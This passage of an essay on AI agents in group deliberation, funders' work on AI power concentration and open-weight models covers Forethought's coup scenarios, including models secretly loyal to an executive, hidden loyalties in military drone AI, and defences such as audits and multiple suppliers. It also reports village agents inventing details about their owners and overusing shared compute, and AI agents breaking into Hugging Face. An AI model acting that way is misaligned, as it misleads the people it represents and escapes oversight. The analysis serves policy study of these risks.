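Even with an AI mediator, people have to turn up, read and write. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents do this for them. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of their views. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges it has enough information. It then writes an opinion, ranks the candidate group statements and sometimes adds one of its own. The Schulze method again picks the winner. Users can change anything their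 agent has written, and the platform immediately recalculates the result. By May 2026, the platform had 159 agents and had hosted 140 deliberations.

The agents tended to write similar opinions. Opinions they wrote from memory scored 0.745 on a measure of textual similarity (higher means more alike), compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar, at 0.747. This matters for decentralization because a thousand people could each control their own agent and still submit much the same opinion.

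Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the platform had ever revised one, even though the platform sent weekly emails pointing out the agent's action most likely to misrepresent them. Some may have been satisfied, and others probably saw no reason to check because little depended on the outcome. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Habermolt's founders warn that an agent nobody corrects ends up reflecting the company that built its model.

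Low and colleagues also report a trade-off between how well a statement represents the group and how useful it is to a policymaker. Two AI judges gave Habermolt's winning statements 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for usefulness, against 3.9 and 2.9 for statements that a single model wrote when told to be specific. The evidence that more specific statements are less representative is weaker. The first judge found that 62 per cent of the time, Habermolt's statements represented the agents better than a baseline did, compared with 26 per cent for the specific statements. The second judge's figures, 93 and 87 per cent, show little trade-off.

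Better agents might solve some of these problems. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a theoretical model of public budgeting in which artificial delegates learned how absent voters tended to vote, and the results matched those under full turnout. But deliberation is supposed to change people's minds, so an agent would also have to predict how its owner would respond to arguments they haven't heard. A small exploratory study in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) suggests this is difficult. Twenty people discussed AI in hiring, and those who had looked for jobs moved much closer to those who hadn't. Simulations of the same discussions produced only about a third to two thirds of that movement. On the reasoning task in the title, the models instead agreed too much.

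### The Agent Village

In June 2026, Edge City and the Cosmos Institute tried personal agents in a community whose members met in person. Edge City runs Edge Esmeralda, a month-long pop-up village in Healdsburg, California, for people in technology, science and the arts. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world*, Krier's essay helped inspire the trial. Everyone who stayed for more than a day could have an agent that had access to the village calendar, recommended events, booked places and dealt with other residents' agents.

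The Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, the organisers' report, counts 239 agents and 4,866 messages from residents, or about 20 per agent. Most early requests were practical, such as where to find dinner. Residents also extended the system. One built a forum where agents wrote 469 posts and worked on a constitution for the village.

Agents also looked for people their owners might like to meet. Residents had told them about 505 wishes, which ranged from finding a co-founder to selling a spare bottle of milk. The results narrowed quickly:

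| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Possible connections found | 9,688 | |
| Suggested to residents | 572 | 6% |
| Accepted, so that the people began chatting | 147 | 26% |

For accepted introductions, the agents typically negotiated for 4.9 seconds, while getting both people to say yes took 20 hours. With agents, searching and bargaining took very little effort, as Krier hoped, but the residents had no more time than before. After one talk, four or five people messaged Ivan Vendrov, one of the experiment's leaders, asking to meet, and arranging the meetings became a chore.

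Some agents invented personal details about their owners or credited them with ideas they had never had. The agents also used up the computing credits that the whole village shared. Each agent was working for its owner, and none had to pay for the shared credits it used. Krier wants agents to bargain over costs like this that they impose on others.

### Dividing a community fund

The village also let AI personas divide $10,000 of real money. Residents created 82 personas, called Sims, on the Simocracy platform. Each had a written "constitution" setting out its owner's values. Simocracy's *Bhutan AI Residency · 2026* (2026) says a constitution takes five minutes to write. The Sims considered 35 proposals over ten rounds of $1,000 each. For every proposal, a Sim explained its reasoning and drew a curve showing how much value it expected from each additional dollar. Software then combined the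 curves using a method called the S-Process.

The software hands out money in small steps, each time to the proposal where the next dollar seems most valuable. Suppose it adds up the Sims' curves and has $400 to spend on two proposals:

| Proposal | Value of first $100 | Second $100 | Third $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-printer filament | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Sauna | 8 | 7 | 5 |

The first $100 goes to filament, the next two to the sauna and the fourth to filament, so each proposal gets $200.

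Under this method, one enthusiast can outweigh many people with mild preferences. If nine Sims each value the next $100 for the sauna at 1, and one Sim values a trauma-imaging study at 10, the study gets the money. This is almost the opposite of bridging. The method suits a fund for experiments, and may help explain why the village paid for a bucket hat made from recycled fishing nets. It could reward a Sim that exaggerates, unless the software puts everyone's curves on the same scale.

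The S-Process came from a setting with more human checks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes how twelve people used it to advise the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn on grants of about $19 million. They drew their own curves and revised them after talking to one another. Tallinn decided how much to defer to each person and could adjust the final amounts.

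In the village, by contrast, the residents did not confirm the allocation before it went on the public record. Simocracy had promised "You confirm" in its slides and said the decision "still lives with you". One owner said their Sim voted much as they would have, and another corrected one of their Sim's votes, but these two comments don't show how well the other 80 Sims represented their owners.

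### What the village can show

The residents had chosen to spend part of their summer among people who enjoy trying new technology, so they were probably much keener on agents than most people. The experiment had no comparison group, and some of the 147 conversations might have started anyway, since residents ate together and went to the same talks. The figures also don't show how many conversations led to anything lasting. The people who ran the experiment wrote the report on it.

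Before the village opened, Edge Esmeralda (2026) predicted that agents would broaden participation in community decisions more than they deepened it, and promised surveys at the start and end. The organisers' report includes no survey results, so it doesn't show whether the prediction was right.

Next, the organisers want to compare three ways of running the same activity: people lead it, agents lead it and people ratify the result, or the two are mixed. This would be a big improvement, but it leaves out the arrangement used for the fund, where agents decided and nobody ratified. Including it would show how much difference ratification makes.

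### What people lose by delegating

The most serious objection to agents like these is that people who let an agent deliberate for them read fewer proposals, hear fewer opposing arguments and have less reason to reconsider. This would be true even if the agents represented everyone perfectly. The organisers themselves write that agents may "increase democratic bandwidth while weakening the formative experience of participation". For Cosmos, this means decentralization conflicts with autonomy. Eighty-two Sims can spread a decision more widely than a committee of five, but the committee members may be the only people who have thought about it. McCord treats autonomy as the more basic principle, so by his own ordering autonomy should take priority.

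The organisers reply that people must be able to authorise, inspect, correct and withdraw what agents do in their name. These safeguards would help with misrepresentation, but Habermolt shows that people may not use them. Mandatory ratification would at least require some action from everyone. But a resident who studied all 35 proposals before approving the result would save little time by having a Sim, and one who approved a short summary would still rely on the Sim's judgement. The organisers recognise that checking isn't enough and say people should stay involved in the parts of participation that refine their views, but they don't yet say which parts those are.

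Delegating to an agent is easier to defend when people would otherwise not participate at all. The Cooperative AI Foundation essay gives the example of a tenants' committee deciding on a rent increase while most tenants are absent. Absent tenants get no practice in deliberating, so they lose little by having an agent speak for them. Even so, Habermolt's founders accept that predicting what someone would want is different from having a mandate to act for them.

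AI can also help people deliberate without taking their place. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three seven-minute activities before a text discussion in groups of three. Some talked to a chatbot that asked about their views, their assumptions and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The chatbot groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups on an index of deliberative quality, and 0.27 higher than the writing groups. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen chatbot group would outscore a randomly chosen video group about 59 per cent of the time.

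That is a small gain, but it came from seven minutes with a chatbot, and people did all the discussing themselves. The same AI model served as both the chatbot and the main judge of the discussions, so its scores may have favoured ways of arguing that it had encouraged. But Li and colleagues checked a sample of the scores against human ratings and found them reliable.

Several of the Cosmos Institute's 2026 grants address these questions. Charlie Thompson's Context Engine uses group deliberation to test whether agents faithfully represent the people behind them, and Dev D. Goyal's Semantic Integrity Harness checks whether an AI preserves a person's stated preferences and limits. Alex Stojanovic's Augmented Assembly bears more directly on the main objection, because its AI delegates will negotiate over a real fund, whereas each Sim judged the proposals on its own. The project will also study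 how deliberation shapes judgement. Andrea Álvarez Marín is building an index of whether legislators who use AI retain independent judgement.

Victor Karl Magnússon is testing how AI-facilitated deliberation changes the structure of people's preferences. The project concerns "single-peaked" preferences, where people can place the options along one line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. With an odd number of voters, one option then beats every other in a head-to-head vote. If deliberation makes preferences more single-peaked, it could make a group's decision clearer even when its members still disagree.

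## Extreme concentration of power and the case for open models

The tools described so far matter only if whoever holds power has some reason to care what other people think. Several funders worry that AI could remove that reason. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, a 2026 call for applications, defines the danger as AI enabling a small group to gain "durable control over the lives of everyone else". Ordinary dictatorships can end when the dictator grows old, foreign powers intervene or citizens rebel, but a regime whose soldiers and officials were AI systems might survive all of these. Longview thinks it plausible that hard-to-reverse steps in this direction could happen within five years.

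### What the funders pay for

The call has twelve priority areas, which fall roughly into four groups:

| Aim | Priority areas |
|---|---|
| Understand the problem | Foundational research; monitoring of developments that governments and companies may keep secret; field-building |
| Constrain models and their makers | AI integrity and secret loyalties; policies for frontier companies; AI that follows the law |
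| Limit what governments do with AI | Oversight of AI in government; autonomous weapons; mass surveillance |
| Strengthen the rest of society | Political economy; AI tools to inform and empower citizens; computing power in democracies |

Typical grants under Longview Philanthropy's call are $100,000 to $2 million a year, so the smallest is ten times the top of Cosmos's usual range. A second track pays individuals to move into the field. Applications closed on 2 July 2026, and Longview lists no awards on its page for the call. Longview wants projects that focus tightly on extreme concentration of power, rather than existing inequalities or technology policy in general. The developers of a tool that helps neighbours agree about a park would need to explain clearly how it makes a takeover less likely.

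An earlier programme, the Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, offered up to $4 million and funded 13 projects. The institute doesn't say how much it awarded in total, but the average was at most about $308,000 if it stayed within that limit. The news organisations CalMatters and The Markup received money to track AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions. OpenMined is building a system in which publishers keep control of their data and are paid for each query.

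The Future of Life Institute sees the danger more broadly, including corporate monopolies and AI systems that take power for themselves. It discouraged projects likely to transfer power from people to AI, "even if decentralized". That seems to count against arrangements like the Agent Village's fund.

### How a small group could take over

Rulers have always needed other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, civil servants can leak or drag their feet, and workers can strike. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three ways in which AI could weaken this check:

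1. A president or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. This needn't involve the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep the rest from intervening.
2. The head of an AI company tells obedient AI systems to build a successor that appears to serve its users but secretly serves the executive. That model passes the loyalty on to the next, and eventually one of its descendants runs weapons or government offices.
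3. A few people keep for themselves systems that are far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design, and use them to get ahead of every rival.

These dangers reinforce one another. Exclusive access makes secret loyalties easier to hide, because an auditor whose own AI is much weaker than the company's may be unable to find them.

All three depend on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when the report came out. Forethought judged that the deception researchers could then train into models was basic and easy to discover. It proposes rules against helping with coups, technical measures to enforce those rules, and sharing information and capabilities among several independent parties. One objection is that a leader strong enough to stage a coup could first remove the safeguards. Forethought replies that some safeguards can't be removed without other people's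 consent, and that many potential coup leaders are opportunists who would act only if it were easy. The second reply is plausible but hard to test, and safeguards that only deter opportunists offer little protection against someone determined.

### Where Cosmos disagrees

| | Cosmos | Longview Philanthropy and Forethought |
|---|---|---|
| Feared actor | Regulators, dominant companies and anyone who builds one view of human nature into widely used systems | AI executives, heads of state and military officials |
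| Route to harm | Gradual loss of self-government, often with people's consent | A takeover that nobody can reverse |
| Remedy | Competition, exit and many institutions that can push back | Rules trained into models, audits, several suppliers and shared access |
| Role of the state | Lean, with courts and some absolute limits | Supervises AI companies and needs close supervision itself |

McCord distrusts arguments that start from catastrophe. In the Cosmos Institute's *Existential Pessimism vs. Accelerationism*, he argues that neither outlook offers a genuinely positive vision. The investor Joe Lonsdale, introducing an interview with McCord, lists four approaches McCord finds inadequate: those of doomsayers, accelerationists, regulators and techno-authoritarians. In Reason, McCord calls for transparency, competition and open debate.

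The disagreement is partly about how much the amount of power matters in itself. In a passage Belshaw quotes, Cosmos argues that freedom has "never depended on power being small", only on its being answerable to several authorities at once. This describes free societies well so far, but unions, professional bodies and local governments can push back because the powerful need something from them, such as labour, expertise, taxes or obedience. If AI can supply the labour and expertise, and its profits can replace the taxes, these bodies could continue to exist but have very little to bargain with. Forethought's first mechanism therefore threatens the remedy that Cosmos prefers.

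McCord's own case for decentralization gives him a reason to take this seriously, since nobody could leave a durable global regime. Cosmos can fairly answer that a state strong enough to police every AI company would itself be the most tempting target for capture, though Krier already leaves catastrophic risks to the state. The funders aren't simply centralizers. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* recommends distributing power as widely as possible, but warns against highly fragmented governance because people would struggle to fund things they all value.

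### Shared projects

In practice, the two camps fund some of the same things. Under AI tools for citizens, Longview Philanthropy invites proposals for collective deliberation platforms and "faithful AI delegates", which could describe several of Cosmos's grants. Forethought has sketched similar tools. One would interview between 3 and 300 people privately, map their disagreements and revise a proposal until the group could accept it. Others would negotiate deals, settle disputes cheaply or introduce people with compatible wishes, much as the village's agents did. Forethought also warns that tools that help people coordinate privately would help companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup. Krier's essay could have covered this risk more fully.

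The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* offers grants of $30,000 to $100,000. One of its themes is "decentralized alignment", in which AI agents monitor and check one another without a central authority. Applications closed on 31 October 2026 and review takes about three months, so awards are probably still to come. Foresight credits some of its ideas to a research map by the Institute for Decentralized AI.

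That institute is the clearest case of overlap, because it is a Cosmos project that runs on a grant from the AI Safety Fund. It launched in September 2025 with five funded visiting posts, four at Oxford and one at Stanford. In *Call for Funded Academic Visitors at Oxford and Stanford*, Yu (2025) defines decentralized AI as AI whose "compute, data, governance, control, and outcomes are distributed across many parties". This definition is much more demanding than Cosmos's line about resisting coercion and capture.

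The institute argues that distributing governance alone is not enough. Suppose ten countries share a model and each has one vote on its use, but all the chips are in one of them. If the other nine vote to stop a military project, the host can ignore them and cut off their access to the model. The institute also accepts that a decentralized system has more points vulnerable to hacking and bribery, which is why the institute's early work is mostly on security.

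### Three premises behind open models

Publishing a model's weights is the simplest way to spread control of it. As a defence against extreme concentration, the case for doing so needs three premises:

1. Closed control of the best models enables domination.
2. Releasing weights spreads that control.
3. The spread doesn't create worse dangers.

The first premise is fairly strong. A company can alter or withdraw a closed model, and its users can't prevent this. Domination would take more than that control, since rival companies can limit one another's power. But Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise.

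The second premise is only partly true. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026, and by six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, rated GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, about equal overall to a closed model from the previous December. These figures may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't easily train for.

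Such comparisons usually measure the lag from a closed model's public release. Forethought points out that companies use their models internally for months before that, so an executive's lead over the public is longer. The value of a lead also depends on the pace of progress. If a capability doubled every year, a model four months behind would have about 80 per cent of the leader's capability. If it doubled every month, the same lag would leave the follower with about 6 per cent, so open models could cease to be a counterweight even if they stayed four months behind.

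### Chips and developers

People also need hardware to run the models they download. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, TechInformed reports. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would fill 1.4 terabytes, more than 40 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte graphics card. Universities can run large models. The Cosmos Institute's *New Decentralized AI Project and Philosophy x Entrepreneurship Series (Sept 2025)* (2025) mentions that an Oxford lab Cosmos helped launch set up a local cluster to run the full DeepSeek V3.1. Households have to wait for smaller models, although Epoch AI found in 2025 that models running on consumer hardware matched earlier frontier performance within a year.

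Most others can rent chips to run an open model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, priced one long test run at about $85 on a closed Anthropic model, compared with $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open, though the DeepSeek model got less far. Renting gives some control back to the owner of the chips, but a customer can move the same open model to another host, which is impossible with a closed one.

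People who download a model's weights can adapt that model, but they depend on someone else to train a better one and release it. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Its more speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many. Developers can also stop releasing weights. Meta built its reputation in AI on open weights, but it offered Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own service, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus.

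Distributed training, in which many sites pool their chips over the internet, could reduce this dependence. The sites must keep their copies of the model synchronized, and ordinary training does this by exchanging updates after every step. Sending a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Researchers reduce this traffic by letting each site train alone for hundreds of steps before merging the results, and by compressing what the sites send.

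The total amount of computing needed for training is harder to get around. If 10,000 volunteers each lent a graphics card that sustained 50 trillion operations a second, they would match the computing used to train Kimi K2.5 in about four and a half months and GPT-5 in just over four years. It would take longer in practice, because these estimates ignore communication delays and the fact that no single card could hold the model. A coalition of universities or mid-sized countries looks more realistic, but somebody would still have to choose the data and decide when to stop training.

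For now, the strongest open models mostly come from China, which is hard to reconcile with Longview's aim of keeping democracies well ahead of authoritarian rivals in computing power. According to an August 2026 essay in Just Security, whose author wants the United States to hold back Chinese developers, CAISI's reports on Chinese open models found serious security weaknesses and close ideological alignment with the Communist Party. Users can retrain a model to change its politics, and its developer can't take it away from them. But users can have a model's weights without understanding them, so a downloaded model could still have a hidden loyalty.

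### Whether openness makes things worse

The third premise is the weakest, at least for the most capable models. AISI explains that developers of closed models can monitor users, ban them and withdraw a model, but permanently lose these options once they publish the weights. Anyone running a private copy can remove its safeguards. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Because releasing weights is irreversible, Cosmos's own reasoning about central planning would put the burden of proof on those who favour release.

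Defenders of openness reply that the same models help people protect themselves. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, considers this overstated, because a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right, since Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to work during an attack and most hospitals don't. The argument is also much stronger for software than for biology, where defenders can't send out a patch overnight.

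Because open models lag behind closed ones, defenders who get the strongest closed systems first have some months to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become public. The Future of Life Institute has also paid the Center for AI Safety to commission research on safeguards that survive tampering. If that research succeeded, it would considerably strengthen the third premise, but AISI says no current approach guarantees safety.

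Forethought favours a middle option between closed and public models. It would share strategic abilities widely, give cyber abilities first to people who secure critical systems, and keep military abilities under several government bodies. Most of the protection against a coup comes from having several independent holders instead of one. Publishing a dangerous model adds less protection and also gives terrorists access. Open models work better against everyday dependence on a few companies than against someone with a secret lead.

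### A secret loyalty in an army's drones

Suppose an executive plants a secret loyalty in a model that an army uses to fly its drones. Forethought's remedies include independent audits, security that applies to even the most senior staff, off-switches that don't rely on a neural network, and several suppliers. If each supplier independently has a 5 per cent chance of harbouring such a loyalty, moving from one supplier to three equal ones cuts the chance that most of the drones are disloyal from 5 per cent to about 0.7 per cent, but raises the chance that some are from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent. The army is safer only if the other two thirds of its drones can stop the disloyal third, and coups have succeeded with much less than a third of an army. The suppliers must also be truly independent, because if all three used the same company's AI to design their systems, one executive at that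 company could compromise them all.

The Cosmos approach helps less here, because newspapers and local associations can't resist something nobody has noticed. An open-weight model would help a little. The army could keep a fixed copy, so that no later update could add a loyalty, and outsiders could search the model for hidden loyalties. But a digital fingerprint of the weights shows only that nobody has changed them since training, and the executive may have added a loyalty by then. Forethought wants auditors to see the training data and code as well, but a developer can release weights without publishing either.

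Cosmos has more to contribute on who the auditors should be. If they all answered to the president, the president could use them to approve a loyal model or shut down a troublesome company. Longview Philanthropy warns applicants that tools for checking a model's integrity could also help the state control training.

### A licence for every frontier model

A government could require a licence for every frontier model. This would be one way to make developers adopt safeguards, as Forethought wants governments to do. But whoever grants the licences would also decide who may have the most powerful AI. A president could approve only friendly companies, and if just one were left, the result would be close to the single centralized project that Forethought advises against. Cosmos would presumably object even to a well-run scheme, because companies might capture a single regulator.

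Events in 2026 support some of that suspicion. Foresight Institute complains that the US Department of Commerce placed export controls on two models with little notice or transparency, and that researchers lost access overnight. A licensing law could guard against this with published criteria, a right to appeal in court and oversight by all major parties in the legislature. Longview Philanthropy invites proposals for "regulating AI without concentrating power", so it evidently considers the problem unsolved.

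Open models make a licence harder to design. If the law exempts them, a developer can avoid scrutiny by publishing its weights. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models leaves out open models. A law that covers them can stop domestic companies from releasing weights, but it can't remove Chinese models that people have already downloaded from circulation. It could therefore tighten central control over domestic developers without reducing criminals' access to open models.

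Foresight Institute proposes insurance as a layer between companies and the state. Insurers would inspect AI companies and charge more for risky practices, and a company that disagreed with one insurer's judgement could try another. This resembles the institutions Cosmos wants and could work well for ordinary security failures. But Foresight acknowledges that the worst harms would be more than any insurer could pay for, and an insurer could not make anyone pay after a successful coup.
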